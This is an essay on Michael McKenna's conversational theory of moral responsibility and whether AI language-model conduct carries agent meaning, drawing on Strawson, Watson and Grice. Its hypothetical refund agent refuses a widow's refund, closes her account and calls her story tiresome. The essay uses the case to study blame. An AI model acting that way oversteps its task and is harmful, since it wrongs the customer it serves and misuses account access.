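# McKenna's conversational theory of responsibility and whether AI conduct carries agent meaning

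## What blame responds to, and how language models produce their outputs

In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), the philosopher Michael McKenna sets out the conversational theory of moral responsibility, an account of what people do when they blame one another. He compares a wrongful act to the opening remark of a conversation. The act has what he calls agent meaning, which comes from the regard or disregard for others with which the person acted. Someone who blames the person replies to the act, and the person blamed can then answer with an apology, an excuse, a justification or defiance.

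McKenna's theory grew out of thinking about human beings. Programs built on language models now answer customers' complaints, write and run code, and spend their users' money, and some of what they do would justify anger if a person did it. Judging whether blame makes sense in such cases requires knowing what blame responds to among people and how these programs produce their words and actions.

### Why the same injury can anger us or not

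Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) takes up an old dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including people's choices. The pessimists, as he called them, held that if determinism is true, nobody really deserves blame. The optimists answered that keeping behaviour within bounds is reason enough for blame and punishment, whether or not determinism is true. Strawson thought this was the wrong sort of reason because it leaves out what blame is like for the people who take part in it. So he set punishment aside for a while and looked at the feelings of those directly involved, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt.

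His main example is someone treading on your hand. The pain may be just as sharp whether he does it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you will not resent the accident. Similarly, you feel grateful to a person who meant to help you, and much less so to one whose plans happened to benefit you. People care about the attitudes behind other people's actions as well as the effects. Sometimes the attitude is the whole injury, since an insult or a deliberate snub may do no other damage. Such cases matter a good deal when the subject is a machine that mostly produces words.

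Blame responds to the quality of will of an agent, the philosophers' word for whoever acts. Quality of will is the regard, or lack of regard, that the agent's conduct shows for other people's interests and for moral considerations. Strawson called the feelings that respond to it reactive attitudes. On his account, they all rest on a demand that others show us some goodwill, or at least no malice or indifference, and we expect more goodwill from a friend than from a stranger on a train. The person on the receiving end of the conduct feels resentment, someone who objects on another's behalf feels indignation, and people feel guilt when they turn the same demand on themselves.

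### Excuses and exemptions

Resentment can go away with or without good reason. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of a 1987 paper, gives the example of someone who jostles you in a crowd. Being tired, or hardened by years in a big city, might keep you from feeling resentment without giving you a reason to drop it. But if you notice that somebody else pushed him, you have a reason to drop it, because the push shows that he did not disregard you.

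A fact of this second sort is an excuse, which shows that a particular act did not express the ill will it seemed to express. If a friend fails to turn up for lunch, you may be annoyed until you hear that her train broke down. Strawson's list of such pleas includes "He didn't mean to" and "He hadn't realized". An excuse removes the charge for one act, but the friend is still someone you could properly resent on another day. A justification also removes a charge, but in that case the person knew what he was doing and had a good reason, such as an emergency.

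An exemption is a fact about the agent that shows they are not a fit target of blame at all. A two-year-old who hits you in the face with a wooden brick may well have meant to, but it would still be odd to hold it against him as you would against his father. Strawson exempts young children and people whose severe mental illness cuts them off from ordinary relationships. He adds a minor group of temporary cases, such as the man who "wasn't himself" or acted under hypnotic suggestion.

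People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt. They see the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". They can feel fear, pity and some kinds of love towards him, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that you can fight a person you see in this way, but you cannot quarrel with him, and you can only pretend to reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards normal adults. A tired negotiator, for example, may study how the other side "works" just for relief from the argument. So taking the objective attitude towards someone does not show that the person is exempt.

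Strawson used this to answer the worry about determinism. He argued that we stop resenting a person with severe delusions because ordinary dealings with them have become impossible, not because causes fixed their behaviour. Determinism, if true, applies to everybody, but it would not make everybody as incapable of ordinary adult relationships as a small child is. He also doubted that human beings could give up reactive attitudes because of a theory, even a correct one.

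### Blame as a message, and two senses of responsibility

Strawson said much less about why we exempt some people from blame. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, reports wide agreement that Strawson's account of how we are oriented towards other people is at best incomplete. Watson identified one of the gaps. If blame simply responds to ill will, anyone who shows ill will should be open to it. But we exempt children and psychotic patients even when they are spiteful or hostile, so blame must depend on something besides the quality of a person's will.

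Watson proposed that a reactive attitude carries a demand, and that a demand makes sense only when its target can understand it. *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, Russell's (2017) review of McKenna's book, quotes Watson's description of reactive attitudes as "incipient forms of communication". They are "incipient" because people often keep their resentment to themselves, even though its natural expression is a complaint to the person who caused it. A small child cannot take in the complaint, because the child has only a faint grasp of how real other people are or of what it is to hurt someone's feelings. Watson noted that scolding the child may do good, and it often does, but it fails as a moral demand because the child cannot understand it as one.

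Watson treated the person under heavy strain differently. Someone who has just lost a job and snaps at you understands your complaint well enough, but the snapping does not reflect what they stand for, and their usual self would object to it as much as you do. Watson therefore concluded that full moral address requires the target to have enough moral understanding and the conduct to reflect the target's moral self. He admitted that the second condition is unclear, since one could say that the outburst shows exactly what that self is like under stress.

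Understanding a demand is also different from obeying it. Most children obey without fully understanding, but strictly speaking, a person has to understand a demand to reject it. Watson pressed the question of how much understanding is enough with the case of Robert Harris, who in 1978 shot two sixteen-year-old boys after taking their car, laughed about it and ate the rest of their lunch. Harris seems to deserve blame if anyone does. Yet if blame presupposes a listener who shares some moral ground with the speaker, then extreme evil exempts a person from blame by putting him too far outside that ground. Watson called this a paradox and concluded that holding people responsible is philosophically less innocent than Strawson had supposed.

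In 1996 Watson drew a further distinction, between attributability and accountability, in a paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility* as the "watershed piece" on the subject. An agent is responsible in the attributability sense when an act reveals something about the agent, so that others can judge the agent by it. An agent is responsible in the accountability sense when others may demand an answer from the agent and direct blame at them. Calling a man cruel because of what he did is a judgement about attributability, while confronting him and expecting him to explain himself or apologise holds him accountable.

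An act can be attributable to someone who is not accountable for it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, point out that you can think an agent cruel and disapprove of what she did while holding that she owes no one an explanation. They describe a form of blame that consists only of this judgement and disapproval, without anger or resentment, and argue that some AI systems could deserve it. Other philosophers deny that there are two senses of responsibility here, and some of them hold that once an act is attributable to someone, no further question of responsibility remains. McKenna's theory concerns accountability, and McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, considers only blame directed openly at a wrongdoer who is in a position to recognise it. The distinction matters in practice for machines because a system might meet the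 conditions for attributability but not those for accountability.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, books and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. Over trillions of tokens, the average error falls.

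The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text. Given the first lines of a spiteful letter, it will probably produce more spite. Contempt and remorse each have recognisable patterns in writing, and a model that has learned them predicts human text better than one that has not. This first phase does not specifically steer the model towards kindness or honesty.

Developers then steer the model by training it further on sample answers that people have written. Next, they ask raters to compare pairs of the model's answers, train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and adjust the first model to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers now have another AI system do part of the rating according to written principles. They also reward the model for completing tasks that a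 computer can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. Watson's remark about scolding applies here because a low score may well improve what a model does later, yet the improvement alone is no evidence that the model took the score as a moral demand.

Developers also give the model a character, which is the name, manner and professed values it presents in a given deployment. Some of the character comes from the feedback phase. The rest often comes from instructions that the company using the model places before the customer's words, and the customer may never see them. With different instructions, the same weights can serve as a chatty shop assistant on one website and a terse programming aid on another.

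A trained model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers someone. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the surrounding program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; close to zero, the most likely token is nearly always chosen. Suppose that after the words "Your complaint is" a model gives "important" a probability of 0.6 and "ridiculous" a probability of 0.01. About one customer in a hundred would then receive the insult, even though the weights and instructions were the same for everyone. It is hard to say whether this is more like treading on a hand by accident or like a rare show of contempt, because the word was drawn by chance but the training and instructions gave it its probability.

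Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps often read like a person weighing up what to do, and the model produces them token by token, like the rest of its output.

### From text to action

A language model that only writes can still insult people, mislead them or give them bad advice. Developers connect models to tools so that they can also do things like search the web, send emails, delete files or pay invoices. The text the model receives includes a description of each tool. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal, tools and a way of saving notes for later, and that can repeat this loop many times.

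A shop might put such an agent in charge of refunds. A widow asks for her money back on a coat she bought for her husband. The agent refuses, closes her account, and writes that her story is tiresome. A human clerk who did this would be showing her contempt, and she would be right to resent it, unless, say, someone else had been using the clerk's login. The agent may have done it because the program drew an improbable token early in the reply, because the shop wrote harsh instructions about refunds, or because of something odd in the training text. It is not obvious which of these, if any, would excuse the agent, or whether it is exempt to begin with, like the child with the brick.

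Strawson's argument about determinism gives a reason for caution about concluding that blame is out of place because causes outside the agent's control produced the email. On his account, a causal history is not what exempts people from blame either. The shop's engineers would respond by restricting or retraining the agent, but this doesn't settle much, because they would be taking the objective attitude, which people sometimes take towards colleagues too.

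The widow's anger responds to something she finds in the email. Does the conduct of such a system express anything that blame could respond to, or does it only appear to? McKenna's theory suggests answering this in four steps, by asking whether the conduct is the system's own, whether it is an act and not just a string of words, whether it expresses a quality of will, and whether the system can understand blame and respond to it.

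## The three stages of McKenna's moral conversation

McKenna explains his theory with a quarrel between two friends, Daphne and Leslie, who usually go to lunch together. In his 2019 version, they meet for coffee and Leslie makes a remark about Hispanics that Daphne takes to be racist. Daphne later arranges lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs and doesn't invite Leslie. Cogley (2013), reviewing McKenna's 2012 book for *Philosophy in Review*, describes a longer version in which the two also work together and Leslie's remark is a joke containing a racial slur. Daphne calls the joke reprehensible and storms off, and later leaves Leslie out of lunch.

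McKenna divides an exchange like this into three stages. Leslie's joke is the moral contribution, Daphne's reaction is the moral address, and whatever Leslie then says for herself is the moral account.

### The joke, the missed lunch and the answer

A moral contribution is an act by a responsible agent whose agent meaning invites the thought that the agent is blameworthy, though further facts can overturn that thought. Leslie probably meant only to be funny when she told Daphne the joke. But if telling it expressed a lack of regard for Hispanic people, that is part of its agent meaning, even if she wasn't trying to tell Daphne so. Omissions, such as sitting by while someone humiliates a colleague, can also open an exchange.

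Speakers normally want their hearers to grasp what they mean, but most people who do wrong would rather nobody noticed. Botting (2016), in *A dialectical model of moral address*, sets out McKenna's reply. A clerk who steals from the till isn't trying to communicate with the shop's owner, but she still shows how little she cares about him, and she understands that somebody could call her to account for it. McKenna thinks this is enough to keep the analogy with conversation useful.

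Daphne addresses Leslie by rebuking her and leaving her out of lunch. She conveys that she objects to the joke, that she expected better, and that Leslie owes her some sort of answer. As Botting points out, the demand at this stage is for an account, and it refers back to the earlier expectation that Leslie failed to meet. Daphne can't sensibly demand that Leslie not tell the joke, because Leslie has already told it. People seldom use the word "blame" to make this demand. If someone deliberately stepped on our foot, most of us would get angry, and it would be very odd to reply "I blame you".

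Leaving Leslie out works as blame because the friends usually have lunch together. If they never had, Leslie would have no reason to notice that Daphne hadn't asked her. The same goes for withholding a greeting or stopping a weekly phone call. McKenna holds that we show resentment largely by changing how we normally treat each other, so there must already be a normal pattern to change. The missing invitation also gets its meaning from the joke. If Daphne had left Leslie out because the restaurant had only one table for two, she would not have been replying to anything.

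Leslie can then give her account. She might apologise, perhaps to the Hispanic friend as well as to Daphne. She might offer an excuse, such as that she didn't know the word was a slur, or a justification, such as that she repeated the joke to warn Daphne about a colleague who had been telling it. Or she might tell Daphne to lighten up, which would give Daphne a better idea of how much Leslie cares. McKenna counts all of these as extending the exchange because each gives the other person reasons to reconsider the act, the agent or the friendship. Daphne could then forgive Leslie, admit that she misjudged her, or stop having lunch with her for good. A remark about the weather would not extend the exchange unless Daphne took it as a refusal to answer.

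The order of the stages can look unfair to Leslie, since Daphne blames her before hearing what she has to say. Botting reports this objection from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who thinks the order presumes guilt and leaves the accused to prove her innocence. McKenna can answer that blame at this stage rests on a thought Leslie may still overturn, and that only punishment has to wait until everyone has considered her side. This answer works less well for the lunch than for a sharp word, because Daphne can take back the word, but Leslie may have missed the lunch by the time she explains herself.

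### What makes a blaming reply fit

A blaming reply can fit what it responds to more or less well. McKenna compares a good one to finding just the right thing to say in response to what someone meant. Daphne's reply fits if Leslie's joke really expressed disregard, but not if Leslie was passing on a warning. McKenna thinks excuses and justifications work by showing that the blame responds to something the person didn't mean.

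A response can also be too severe to fit. Cogley gives the example of Daphne immediately trying to get Leslie fired. On McKenna's view, Daphne's response has to be strong enough to convey her disapproval and hurt, but it does not have to make Leslie suffer as much as the joke hurt anyone else. He thinks blame can fit a wrong better than prison does. A court might give five years to an armed robber, a rapist and a corrupt banker alike, and it is hard to see why five years is the apt response to any of their crimes. But leaving Leslie out of a lunch with a Hispanic friend is clearly connected to what she did.

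For McKenna, Daphne doesn't have to be angry to blame Leslie. Some philosophers who doubt that anyone deserves resentment suggest that we instead express sadness, urge wrongdoers to do better and, if necessary, see less of them. According to Cogley, McKenna replies that Daphne has still blamed Leslie if she intends Leslie to recognise the sadness, urging or distance as a response to the joke, and Leslie does.

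Cogley doubts that fit explains as much as McKenna wants it to. "What time is it?" makes sense at almost any point in almost any conversation, but resentment is appropriate only when a responsible person has done wrong out of insufficient regard. McKenna could say that he means fit with a particular act, and that a question about the time is not a reply to Leslie's joke at all. But then the judgement that Leslie did something wrong explains most of why resentment is appropriate, and the comparison with conversation mainly helps to explain why one response suits her wrong better than another.

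### How blame harms, and how it differs from punishment

McKenna's account of why blame hurts draws on Joel Feinberg's idea of welfare interests, which are roughly the things anyone needs to pursue whatever else they want. Blame can set back three of them. When Daphne and others avoid Leslie, she loses some of her ability to have normal dealings with people. When they demand that she explain herself, they interfere with her freedom to live her personal life as she likes. Being the object of a friend's anger can also unsettle her emotionally.

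McKenna resists the view, held by some philosophers, that blame is a kind of informal punishment, because it would expose blame to all the objections to retribution, such as the charge that it is disguised vengeance. On his theory, punishment is usually a later stage that responds to the wrongdoer's account as well as to the original act. Punishment can include confinement, fines and physical harm, while blame harms only the three interests above. Someone who punishes intends to harm, whereas Daphne may only want to object and get an answer, even though she knows that this will hurt.

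McKenna has since brought blame and punishment closer together. In a review of McKenna's 2024 book *Responsibility and Desert*, Piovarchy (2025) reports that both now aim to get the wrongdoer to feel a fitting kind of guilt. Punishment is a way to press the point when the wrong was bad enough to warrant it. This makes it harder to distinguish blame from punishment by intention, because guilt is painful and a person who aims at it seems to be aiming at a harm. Piovarchy struggles to see how using punishment to force a point on someone who protests could count as persuasion, or as respect for them as a partner in a conversation. He also finds the framework so flexible that its defenders can describe many different responses as fitting replies, which makes it harder to settle disagreements about what an act meant.

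### Why a fitting reply may still be wrong to give

Even if Daphne's response fits Leslie's joke perfectly, it could still be wrong to hurt Leslie with it, just as a cutting remark can be an excellent reply and also cruel. McKenna grants that being meaningful is the wrong kind of reason for a practice that harms people, and he repeats the concession in *Responsibility & desert* (2024). Something else has to justify the harm, and he thinks one could appeal to fairness, to principles that people could reasonably agree on, or to good consequences, and still keep the conversational theory.

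McKenna's own proposal in 2019 was basic desert. On this view, a wrongdoer deserves blame just because of how she acted, for instance because she knowingly and freely did wrong, and no further principle explains why. He asks the reader to compare two worlds in which someone makes a hurtful, racist remark. In one, nothing unpleasant happens to her as a result. In the other, people blame her, and she suffers the three harms to a moderate degree. He thinks the second world is better but admits that others will think it worse because it contains more harm.

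From this he derives a principle about reasons. Harming a blameworthy person by blaming her, within the limits of those three harms, is noninstrumentally good, meaning good other than as a means to something else, which gives people a reason to blame her. It does not give them a duty, since requiring every victim to confront the person who wronged them would be too much, and other considerations can outweigh the reason. He thinks mere permission to blame would be too weak, because the hurt blame causes already counts against blaming.

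McKenna also explains what is good about this harm. Exclusion harms Leslie only because she is committed to belonging to a moral community, and that commitment is good. Daphne's blame expresses her own commitment to morality, and their exchange is meant to keep the community together. Pereboom replied that these points make the harm useful at best. The pain of a vaccination serves health, but nobody thinks the pain is itself part of flourishing. McKenna answered that grief also hurts, yet a life in which someone felt nothing at a parent's death would be worse, whatever the consequences.

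Dana Nelkin, another critic, replies to this sort of example that the caring is good and the pain merely comes with it. McKenna denies that the two can be separated. He may be right about grief, but nobody inflicts grief on a mourner in response to what she did. When Daphne blames Leslie, she chooses to do something that hurts Leslie, and that choice is what needs justifying. McKenna also leaves open whether anyone deserves blame in this sense. He thinks nobody would without free will, though he believes most people have it.

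An AI system may not have any of the interests that McKenna lists. The refund agent that insulted the widow does not have lunch with anyone. If it also has no emotional stability or personal life to disrupt, her complaint does not harm it, and she needs no special justification for sending it. But McKenna's reasons for thinking blame is good would then apply only in part. Her blame would still express her commitment to morality, but it would not appeal to any concern the agent has about its place among other people.

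### Blame that the wrongdoer never hears

McKenna's central case is directed blame, in which the blamer confronts the wrongdoer. Much blame involves no such confrontation, as when people complain to friends about their bosses, silently resent their brothers or condemn politicians who died long ago.

Russell objects that even when the wrongdoer is available, someone who has suffered a serious injury may find the idea of talking to them repugnant or pointless. The victim may still want to tell other people, so that they will endorse the norm the wrongdoer broke and support the victim, or may just need to vent. Russell thinks that in grave cases, telling others may well be the primary form of openly expressed blame, whereas McKenna's model makes it secondary or marginal.

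Stafford (2015) describes psychological work by Malle and colleagues that points to the same conclusion. On their account, blame addressed to observers in the offender's absence can express anger, reaffirm norms and seek agreement as a first step toward excluding the offender. Blame addressed to the offender as persuasion aims to restore social balance, and works best when it is thoughtful and not too heated. If this is right, complaining to third parties is not a rehearsal for confronting the wrongdoer, because the two have different aims.

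McKenna takes directed blame as the clearest case of blame and understands other cases by how closely they resemble it. He does not claim that every case has the features of directed blame, and Botting notes that he is not looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. In a 2016 reply to three critics, McKenna also allows that there might be a point in blaming someone as a moral protest, which signals one's moral status and demands to other people. This brings him closer to Russell's view but does not settle which kind of blame is more basic, and a list of people's reasons for speaking up probably can't settle that either.

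The disagreement matters for machines. Suppose the widow posts the refund agent's email online with an angry comment. She is speaking to other customers and perhaps to the shop's managers, and her purpose doesn't depend on the agent understanding the comment. If speaking to others in this way is the primary form of blame, then blaming an AI system is much more ordinary than McKenna's model suggests. It would not follow that the agent is responsible. Russell's earlier work is one of McKenna's sources for the idea that a responsible agent must be able to hold others responsible.

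Private blame raises a different problem because it has no audience. Driver (2016) argues in *Private Blame* that we sometimes blame people without intending to communicate, and that McKenna's model cannot adequately account for this. Brink and Nelkin (2024) object similarly to communicative theories of blame in general. McKenna answers that private resentment depends on public resentment for its identity, since we know what resentment is by the behaviour and expressions that typically go with it.

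This is a plausible account of how people learn to recognise the emotion, but it is less clear that it explains what justifies a particular case of silent resentment. Russell handles such cases by separating two questions he thinks McKenna conflates, whether the resentment is justified and whether it would be justified to express it here and now, to this person. You might be right to resent your father but wrong to say so at his deathbed. On Russell's view, justified blame need not serve any dialogue.

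Self-blame is awkward for McKenna too, since it doesn't require anyone else. In *Guilt and Self-Blame within a Conversational Theory of Moral Responsibility*, McKenna acknowledges that making guilt central to responsibility, as some philosophers now do, appears to threaten theories like his. The change that Piovarchy describes gives guilt a larger place within the conversational theory, as something people try to bring about in those they blame.

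McKenna explains blame of the dead and the absent by asking how the blamer would respond to the wrongdoer, and converse with them, if the two were together and the blamer could change how they normally dealt with each other. A woman who blames her dead grandfather for beating her mother would have told him what she thought, or refused to sit at his table. We can understand her blame because we can imagine her responding to him in these ways.

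Russell accepts that this is consistent, but thinks it is necessary only because McKenna ties blame so closely to expressing it. The hypothetical also has trouble with a victim who would never speak to her attacker even if she met him. McKenna could reply that crossing the street to avoid him would itself be an answer, much like the missed lunch. That seems right for some victims, but others would avoid him out of fear and might blame him as much as anyone.

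Botting suggests a different way of handling absent wrongdoers. He replaces the blamer's emotions with commitments, the positions that someone has to accept in a properly conducted argument. A person is responsible if they have no winning strategy in that argument, meaning that they could not meet the demand for an account with reasons the other side should accept. This can be true even if nobody is angry or present. Botting offers the idea as a programme and does not defend it in detail. It would be convenient for judging AI conduct, since one could ask what answers were available before deciding whether the system could give them. But Botting still requires that the person be capable of taking part, so one would eventually have to decide whether the system is capable.

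### Whether the theory needs the conversation

Vargas welcomes conversational theories for drawing attention to neglected parts of our practices, but asks how much they explain on their own. He also asks how independent they are of claims about free will, and what powers a responsible agent has according to them. He recommends a more thoroughly social conception of responsibility, similar to McKenna's.

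McKenna intended some of this incompleteness, because he wanted people on either side of the free will debate to be able to accept his theory. In his 2016 reply, he pointed out that Carl Ginet had adopted a theory of control compatible with determinism and added the requirement that free acts be undetermined. McKenna thinks Ginet was probably wrong to add this, but he sees no contradiction in it. Someone could presumably add the same requirement to the conversational theory. McKenna refers readers to his papers on how agents respond to reasons for the abilities that free action involves.

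An important part of what makes an agent responsible therefore comes from outside the comparison with conversation, as does the justification for the harm of blame. The comparison explains what blame responds to and how the responses are related. This is still substantial, but a person could agree with all of it and remain undecided about whether anyone, human or otherwise, is responsible.

McKenna emphasises that a moral exchange is structured like a conversation. Russell also suspects that it matters more that responsible agents actually use language, because we need it to put moral norms into words and to tell one reaction from another. If he is right, language is part of what makes responsibility possible, and the resemblance between acts and remarks is less important.

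### Opening an exchange and completing one

A moral exchange can stop after its first stage. When a clerk steals from the till, nobody may notice, the owner may notice and say nothing, or the clerk may die before the owner finds out. McKenna would still count the theft as a moral contribution, because it makes a conversation possible even if nobody responds. To complete the exchange, someone else must direct blame at the agent, and the agent must answer. A defiant answer is enough, and the two need not reconcile.

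Daphne's anger cannot open the exchange by itself. Russell explains that, for McKenna, being responsible and holding people responsible each partly explain the other. McKenna rejects the idea he finds in Strawson that holding people responsible is more basic than their being responsible. He also rejects the opposite view, that we could settle whether someone is responsible without mentioning our practices of blame. So if enough people began to scold their refund agents, that alone would not make the agents responsible. The agents' conduct would also need to have a meaning that the scolding responds to.

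On McKenna's theory, a system that acted with contempt but could not respond to a complaint would not have opened a moral conversation in the full sense. He restricts moral contributions to responsible agents, and he thinks such agents must be able to take both sides of the exchange. Someone else can speak for an agent who lacks these abilities, as a parent does when she explains that her son is only two. The shop's engineers might speak for the refund agent in the same way. They would be offering an exemption, and if they were right, the widow would have been mistaken to think that a moral conversation had begun.

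McKenna has left some room for a position in between. In a note to his 2016 reply, he considers Finn, an imagined agent willing to harm others for trivial personal gain. He says he now finds it more credible than he once did that Finn's conduct is attributable to her although she is not accountable for it.

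## What gives an act its agent meaning

McKenna modelled agent meaning on speaker meaning, a notion from the philosophy of language. Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion, as distinct from what the words mean in the language. He thinks an act relates to the person who does it somewhat as a sentence relates to the person who says it. The comparison works well for some acts, but McKenna had to loosen it to cover those it fits badly.

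### Meaning something by a remark

The best-known account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Meaning* (1957) begins with two ways of using the verb "to mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Somebody also meant something by the rings, which isn't true of the spots. Grice called this second kind of meaning nonnatural, and he asked what a person has to do to produce it.

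For Grice, meaning something takes more than wanting someone to believe it, even if you are open about what you want. He imagines leaving a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. The handkerchief doesn't mean that the man did it, and the trick would fail if the detective realised why it was there. In another case, a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is and hopes that she will help. She may well realise that the child wants her to notice, but Grice thinks the child has only let her know something, not told her.

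Grice finds the missing part by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose you want Mr X to know that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph of the two of them would make him suspicious even if you left it in his room by accident. A drawing of the same scene works only if he realises that you are trying to inform him, since otherwise he might think you were doodling. So Grice proposes that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. The recognition must also give the audience a reason, not just cause a reaction. If someone blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt of yours, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything.

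Grice uses "utterance" loosely enough to include gestures, and some ordinary acts meet his conditions. If you deliberately ignore an acquaintance in the street, you can expect to hurt him only if he recognises that you meant to, so Grice is inclined to say you meant something by it. An examiner who fails a student out of spite doesn't mean anything by the mark, even if he wants the student to notice the spite. Grice also says that if his college stopped his salary he would accuse it of ruining him, but if it cut the salary by half a crown he might accuse it of insulting him.

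### From sentences to acts

McKenna's early conference paper *A Speaker-Meaning Theory of Moral Responsibility* borrows another of Grice's examples. Someone says that if he is "helping the grass to grow," he will have no time for reading. Taken literally, the remark is about gardening. But if the conversation is about disasters that he may not live to see, he may mean that the dead at least don't have to hear about the horrors of the world. His hearers can work this out because they share some beliefs with him, such as that people bury the dead and that bodies feed plants. They also know what the sentence ordinarily means and can tell that gardening would be an odd thing to bring up just then.

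McKenna's parallel for acts is a quarrel between the cartoon bears Yogi and Booboo. Booboo finds Yogi eating from Booboo's picnic basket and asks how he could steal it. Suppose Yogi replies, truthfully, that he thought the basket was his own. Booboo had taken the act as one takes a sentence literally, because eating someone else's lunch normally indicates that you were willing to steal it. Yogi supplies a context in which the act indicates something else. He relies on beliefs that Booboo shares, such as that eating your own lunch isn't wrong and that the two baskets look alike. He also has to see that his act looks like theft, or he wouldn't understand why Booboo wants an explanation.

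McKenna therefore thinks that types of act have conventional meanings, much as sentences do, and that a person's motive can differ from the conventional one. Grice had observed that we presume people intend what their words normally convey, and the normal consequences of what they do, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. An excuse such as Yogi's gives us such a reason.

The two cases are not quite alike, though. The man who talks about the grass knows his hearers will look past the literal meaning and chooses his words accordingly. Yogi was just eating lunch, not playing on the usual meaning of anything. McKenna's comparison of Booboo to someone who overhears a remark without knowing its context is closer, but the gap between how Yogi's act looked and what it was still comes from his ignorance, not from any skill in expressing himself.

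McKenna also uses the comparison to suggest that if determinism threatened our ability to act responsibly, it should equally threaten our ability to master a language, which it doesn't seem to do. He admits that this "certainly is no argument". People who worry about determinism usually worry about whether anyone deserves the harm of blame, and mastering a language doesn't expose anyone to a comparable harm.

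### Wrongdoers who aren't telling anyone anything

Grice's analysis fits the later stages of the quarrel. When Booboo asks how Yogi could steal his food, he wants Yogi to recognise that he is asking for an explanation, and to give one partly because he recognises this. But Yogi had no such intention when he opened the basket, and neither did the clerk when she stole from the till. Some wrongs, such as verbal abuse, consist in communicating something, but many don't, and a general theory of responsibility has to cover both. McKenna concludes that the theft does not strictly have Grice's kind of meaning, and that at most its meaning is similar in structure.

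In his 2012 book, McKenna bases an act's agent meaning on an ability of the agent, where Grice based a speaker's meaning on an intention. According to *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a critical paper that quotes the book, McKenna requires that a responsible agent understand that other people are liable to take her acts as signs of the quality of her will. She must be able to appreciate how they could interpret what she does and to adjust her behaviour accordingly. She need not make any adjustment or think about any of this when she acts. She only has to be able to act "as if her actions were morally significant bearers of meaning". McKenna says her acts have meaning because she is an agent of this sort.

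A driver parks across a wheelchair ramp because the spot is close to the shop. His parking has agent meaning because, if someone asked him, he could see at once how a wheelchair user would take it, and he could have parked elsewhere for that reason. It has this meaning even though he isn't trying to tell wheelchair users that they don't matter and may not think about them at all. A branch that falls across the same ramp has no agent meaning, though it blocks the ramp just as much.

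This requirement may be too weak. The same critical paper describes Sandra, who has picked up a foreign language by ear. She knows many whole sentences and when to use them, and she can correct other people's mistakes, but she couldn't say which part of "Is the train on time?" refers to the train. The paper compares her with the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols without understanding them. Her moral counterpart, Martin, has learned by watching other people which acts provoke which reactions. He blames people at the right moments, and he knows that others take his own acts to express attitudes and usually identify those attitudes correctly. But morality is like choreography to him, and he can't see many of the considerations that move everyone else. The paper concludes that Martin can carry on a moral conversation without being fully responsible.

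McKenna could answer that knowing which reactions to expect falls short of appreciating what people are reacting to. If Martin can't see why anyone minds being robbed, he can predict his victims' anger without grasping what they think his theft shows about him. This reply is plausible, but it depends heavily on what "appreciate" means, and McKenna's emphasis on outward behaviour makes it harder for him to say what Martin lacks.

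The paper's own application of the point is less convincing. It imagines Adam, an autistic man who has trouble identifying his own and other people's emotions and gets by with rules learned from experience, and it concludes that he isn't fully responsible either. The paper reports that McKenna and Shoemaker both worried that Adam either lacks one of the abilities McKenna requires, and so is no counterexample, or has them and is responsible, though his autism may sometimes excuse him. The paper looks for a middle ground, but its description of Adam seems to fit the second option better. Other people's distress moves him, and he has worked out rules for treating them properly. Someone who has to learn by rule what hurts people, and then takes care not to do it, seems to show them regard.

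### Who settles what an act means

In the early paper, McKenna holds that an act's meaning depends on the agent's motive and her society's conventions, but not on how the people affected interpret it. He says that a person has a morally criticisable motive if and only if the motive violates what morality requires and she formed it with a mastery of the conventions that link types of act to types of motive in her community and embody its understanding of morality.

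McKenna's condition about violation refers to what morality requires, not to what the community thinks it requires. A slave owner's motive for selling a child away from its mother was no better even if his neighbours saw nothing wrong with the sale. The condition about conventions matters in a different kind of case. Suppose that in one town it is an insult to leave a party without saying goodbye to the host, while in another it is polite, because it saves the host from getting up. A visitor from the second town who doesn't know the custom in the first has not insulted anybody by slipping out of a party there, whatever his host thinks. If he later learns the custom, he can insult a host by leaving the same way.

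Grice was sympathetic to explaining what a sign means in general by what people mean by it on particular occasions. McKenna, by contrast, makes the agent's motives depend on conventions she has already mastered. He may go too far. A boy who grew up outside any community could presumably still enjoy hurting animals, and it would be strange to say that nobody could criticise his motive. The condition is more believable as a requirement for being answerable to other people, which is how the later theory uses it.

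The person who acts can also be wrong about what the act means. Leslie might sincerely deny that her joke came from contempt and be mistaken about her own motives.

In the early paper, McKenna assumed as a working hypothesis that being responsible for actions is more basic than holding people responsible, and would explain the rest. By 2012 he held that each partly explains the other, a middle position he calls the modest metaphysical interpretation. Michael Zimmerman, among others, still puts being responsible first. He compares blaming someone to judging, truly or falsely, that there is a debit in the person's ledger. On his view, such a debit would be there even if no one had ever practised blame.

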